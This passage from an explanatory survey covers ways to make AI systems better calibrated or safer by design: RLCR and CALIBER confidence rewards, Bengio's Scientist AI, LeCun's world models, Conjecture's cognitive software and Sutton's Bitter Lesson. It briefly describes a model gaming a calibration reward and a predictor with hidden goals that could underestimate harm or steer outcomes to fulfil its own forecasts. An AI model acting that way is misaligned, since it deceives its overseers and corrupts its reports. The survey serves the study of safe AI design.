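If the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence earns an average reward of 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while stating 100% earns only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that probability honestly, its average reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term of the reward, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

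The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
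|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary outcome RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. On unfamiliar subjects, however, stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

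The base model's figure is surprising, since base models are often well calibrated when testers measure confidence by how often each answer comes up. Such calibration apparently does not ensure that a base model can state its confidence in words.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether asking a model to reflect was enough. Prompting the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. At least for calibration, changing the reward worked much better than prompting the model to reflect.

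*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by asking the model for its confidence both before and after it reasons, because it has different information at each point. Beforehand it can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one, while afterwards it can assess a particular answer. If three of eight attempts at a question are right, the training target for the first estimate is therefore 37.5% in all eight attempts. The target for the second is 100% in the three right attempts and 0% in the other five.

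The team trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows the calibration error of the smaller model's second estimate and the best result from several methods in which the model gives only one estimate.

| Test | CALIBER's accuracy | Ordinary outcome RL | Best method with one estimate | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78.0% | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
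| GPQA (advanced science) | 38.2% | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 63.0% | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.0% | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |

After ordinary RL, the model got 39% of the science questions right while stating almost 100% confidence on average. CALIBER corrected most of this overconfidence. It still left the model far too confident on SimpleQA, although a model could lower its error there just by giving every answer low confidence. The larger model had the lowest error on the other three tests, but a method with one estimate did slightly better on SimpleQA. The mathematics results may be slightly too favorable, because the team used the same test questions to choose which version of each model to report.

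The difference between the two estimates measures how much the model learned from processing its own work. On the three unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence moved slightly in the right direction, rising by an average of 5.0 points after a right answer and falling by 3.6 points after a wrong one.

Both methods are forms of post-training, so they change what developers train but don't reduce the amount of training. Accuracy also stays about the same. They make the system more predictable, since a user or a program can send low-confidence answers to someone who can check them.

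### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A model trained with RLCR has still learned by imitating people's writing and pursues a reward. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, regards imitation and rewards as the sources of dangerous behaviour and wants to remove both. His non-profit organisation LawZero is designing Scientist AI. Its central part, a neural network called the Predictor, takes a statement and gives the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the Predictor's answer is 0.05.

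The design depends on sorting the training text. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record of who said what, so "Red is the best color" becomes the fact that a certain person said it. The truth of a factual claim is a separate unknown, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence.

This addresses two weaknesses of training on plain text. The Predictor should use what it learns about how often people lie to estimate how reliable their statements are, rather than to produce false statements equally often. It would also not need to invent birthdays, since it could give every possible date a low probability.

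Training must reward the Predictor only for matching a fixed set of data, not for the effects of its predictions. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers, and the surrounding program uses these forecasts as a safeguard. Suppose a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55%. The program then has the Predictor estimate the probability that releasing this number would cause harm. If that estimate is 30%, the program withholds the number.

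Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training favours some Predictors over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

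Those numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards that coordination. Both arguments are plausible, but the inequality is only as reliable as they are. The argument about R considers randomly initialised networks, so it would not apply directly to a Predictor built from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate schemers.

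The result covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, agents built around the Predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could contain beliefs that it can't express as statements. They describe what the sorting step must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it, and LawZero acknowledges that the assumptions need testing. Scientist AI would still need a large training run, which would replace both next-token prediction and preference training.

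Scientist AI's Predictor is supposed to learn to give consistent probabilities, because its training penalises those that contradict one another. A small study, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), examines whether existing models already do this. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and says a report is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it is careless. Its probability for the report should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Potash asked seven current models for each of these probabilities in separate conversations.

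The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger differences, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. More reasoning did not explain why the first two were more consistent, since GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900.

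The best models have therefore come close to this kind of consistency without special training, at least on 90 fairly simple problems. That weakens one practical reason for building a Predictor, but not the main one, which is that a model with consistent probabilities can still deceive. Consistency also didn't guarantee accuracy, as even GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were typically several points from the truth. But in all seven models, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so a user could find unreliable answers by looking for contradictions, without knowing the right answers.

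Time may be a bigger obstacle for Scientist AI. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, reports that critics think the approach would be less technically solid in practice. They also think it may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so quickly and are so expensive to match.

### Planning with a model of the world

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks predicting one token after another is the wrong foundation for reasoning. One of his arguments is that small errors compound over a long answer, but this is an exaggeration, for the same reasons as with agents on long tasks.

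Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a system that separates knowledge from goals. A learned world model predicts the outcome of each possible action, a cost module scores those outcomes, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The designer writes part of the cost module, and training cannot change that part. A rule written there, such as "stay away from people", would apply from the first day without needing thousands of examples of good behaviour.

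The world model still needs a great deal of training. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), the best-known test of the idea, learned from more than a million hours of video. It predicted a simplified internal description of the missing parts rather than every pixel, which let it ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. After training on less than 62 more hours of robot-arm video, it could plan the movements of arms in laboratories it had not seen before. It picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts.

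This is impressive for so little practice with robots, but it is far from reliable, and the ability to move a cup is little evidence of an ability to reason in words. The approach also faces the same difficulties as guaranteed safe AI, except that they apply to the cost module instead of the safety specification. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop the approach at a new company.

### Building reasoning out of small programs

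The company Conjecture would keep the language model but give it less to do. Its 2024 roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, compares current AI to a database program so tangled that its engineers have to run millions of tests after every change. The roadmap proposes "cognitive software", short programs that combine ordinary code with small requests to a language model. People could read each program, watch it run and trace an error to a particular step.

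One inspiration is Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and reusing them in later ones. Voyager also shows how a collection of readable programs can become too messy for anyone to understand. It began with sensible programs for tasks such as making a chest, but later accumulated clumsy ones with names like "mineFiveCoalOresV2".

Conjecture has a more radical idea for training, an "empty language model" that would first learn only patterns, such as grammar and ways of reasoning. Developers would then add facts one at a time and check what the model inferred from each. If this worked, they would know exactly which facts the model contained, and it could in principle answer "I don't know" to questions about anything else. The company judged such a model too expensive to build and focused on fine-tuning existing models instead.

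The roadmap reports progress but no measurements, so there is no evidence yet that cognitive software makes fewer errors than a language model working alone. Conjecture has released Tactics, a platform for writing these programs, and is advertising on its website for partners to develop it. For now, the proposal doesn't change how the model is trained, and the model can still give a wrong answer to any request inside a program.

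### What a newborn animal already has

Animals seem to show that competent behaviour does not need extensive training. A foal can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without lessons. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the brain's structure at birth, which the genome specifies, rather than from clever learning during the animal's life. In his view, this structure also lets the animal learn quickly.

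The genome cannot contain a complete wiring diagram, however. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes about 37 bits to name the neuron at the other end of a connection. A full list would need

10¹¹ × 10³ × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain, and Zador suggests that this limit favours rules that work in many situations. By comparison, the larger Olmo 3 model takes up about 64 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, about 85 times the size of the genome.

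The usual reply is that evolution was a very long training process, so the foal's competence still came from training. Zador largely accepts this, comparing the training of an artificial network to evolution and individual learning combined. On that view, a newborn animal resembles a pretrained model more than an untrained one. Developers already copy a pretrained model instead of repeating its training, and LIMA turned one into a passable assistant with only 1,000 examples.

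Zador and colleagues later tested the idea of a compact genome in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a small network to generate the parameters of a much larger one, which could then perform its task fairly well without any training of its own. The larger network's initial ability still depended on the smaller network's training.

Innate structure can still reduce the total amount of learning. György and colleagues give a mathematical reason, using the rule for comparing two numbers. Swapping the numbers and reversing every answer turns "at least as large" into "larger". A learner that treats both numbers alike, and "yes" and "no" alike, therefore favors neither rule. The team proves that such learners, which include a basic type of neural network, need at least half a million random examples to learn the right rule for 20-digit numbers. A learner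 with a built-in bias toward that rule doesn't need as many, but the same bias would hinder learning if the other rule were correct.

Convolutional networks, which are used in image recognition, are a successful example of built-in structure. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image. A 5-by-5 filter has 25 adjustable numbers, while connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an equally large output takes 100 million. The filter also responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn the pattern separately for each position. This works because the designers knew that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image, but it is harder to name a comparable fact about good advice.

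### Sutton's argument against designed-in knowledge

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, doubts that such designs will work best in the long run. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods outperform those that rely on human knowledge once computing gets cheap enough. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those built on the insights of strong players, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision followed a similar pattern. Building in knowledge usually helped at first, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

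The recent history of machine reasoning mostly supports Sutton. Around 2023, researchers wrote elaborate procedures for language models to follow when breaking up a problem, exploring alternatives and backtracking. Models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning have since outperformed most of these procedures. Sutton's argument also gives a reason to doubt formal languages for reasoning, and György and colleagues note that a language designed by people could limit the whole system.

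The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that the successful methods also contain a lot of human design, citing convolutional networks as one example. Their positions are closer than they look, because Sutton objects mainly to building in people's ideas about how to solve a problem. The designers of a convolutional network decide that it will apply the same filter across an image, but the network still learns which features to detect.

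Sutton's examples also mostly concern how capable a system is, not whether it is right every time. DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero learned its strategy by playing itself, but its designers gave it the rules. Poor learning could therefore make it lose, but not play an illegal move. In mathematics, a proof checker similarly rejects invalid proofs, even if the system writing them has learned poorly. In both cases, more computing improved the learned part without anyone having to replace the fixed part.

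If Sutton is right, RLCR and CALIBER should remain useful, because they change only the reward and let the model learn how to estimate confidence. LeCun's design is more likely to be overtaken, because it learns its knowledge of the world but has a division into modules that is fixed in advance. Scientist AI uses a general learning method but also needs people to decide how to sort claims from facts. Conjecture's approach is the most likely to be overtaken, since its programs spell out reasoning steps that larger models have repeatedly learned for themselves. But Conjecture aims to let people understand each step, and a more capable model would not automatically provide that.
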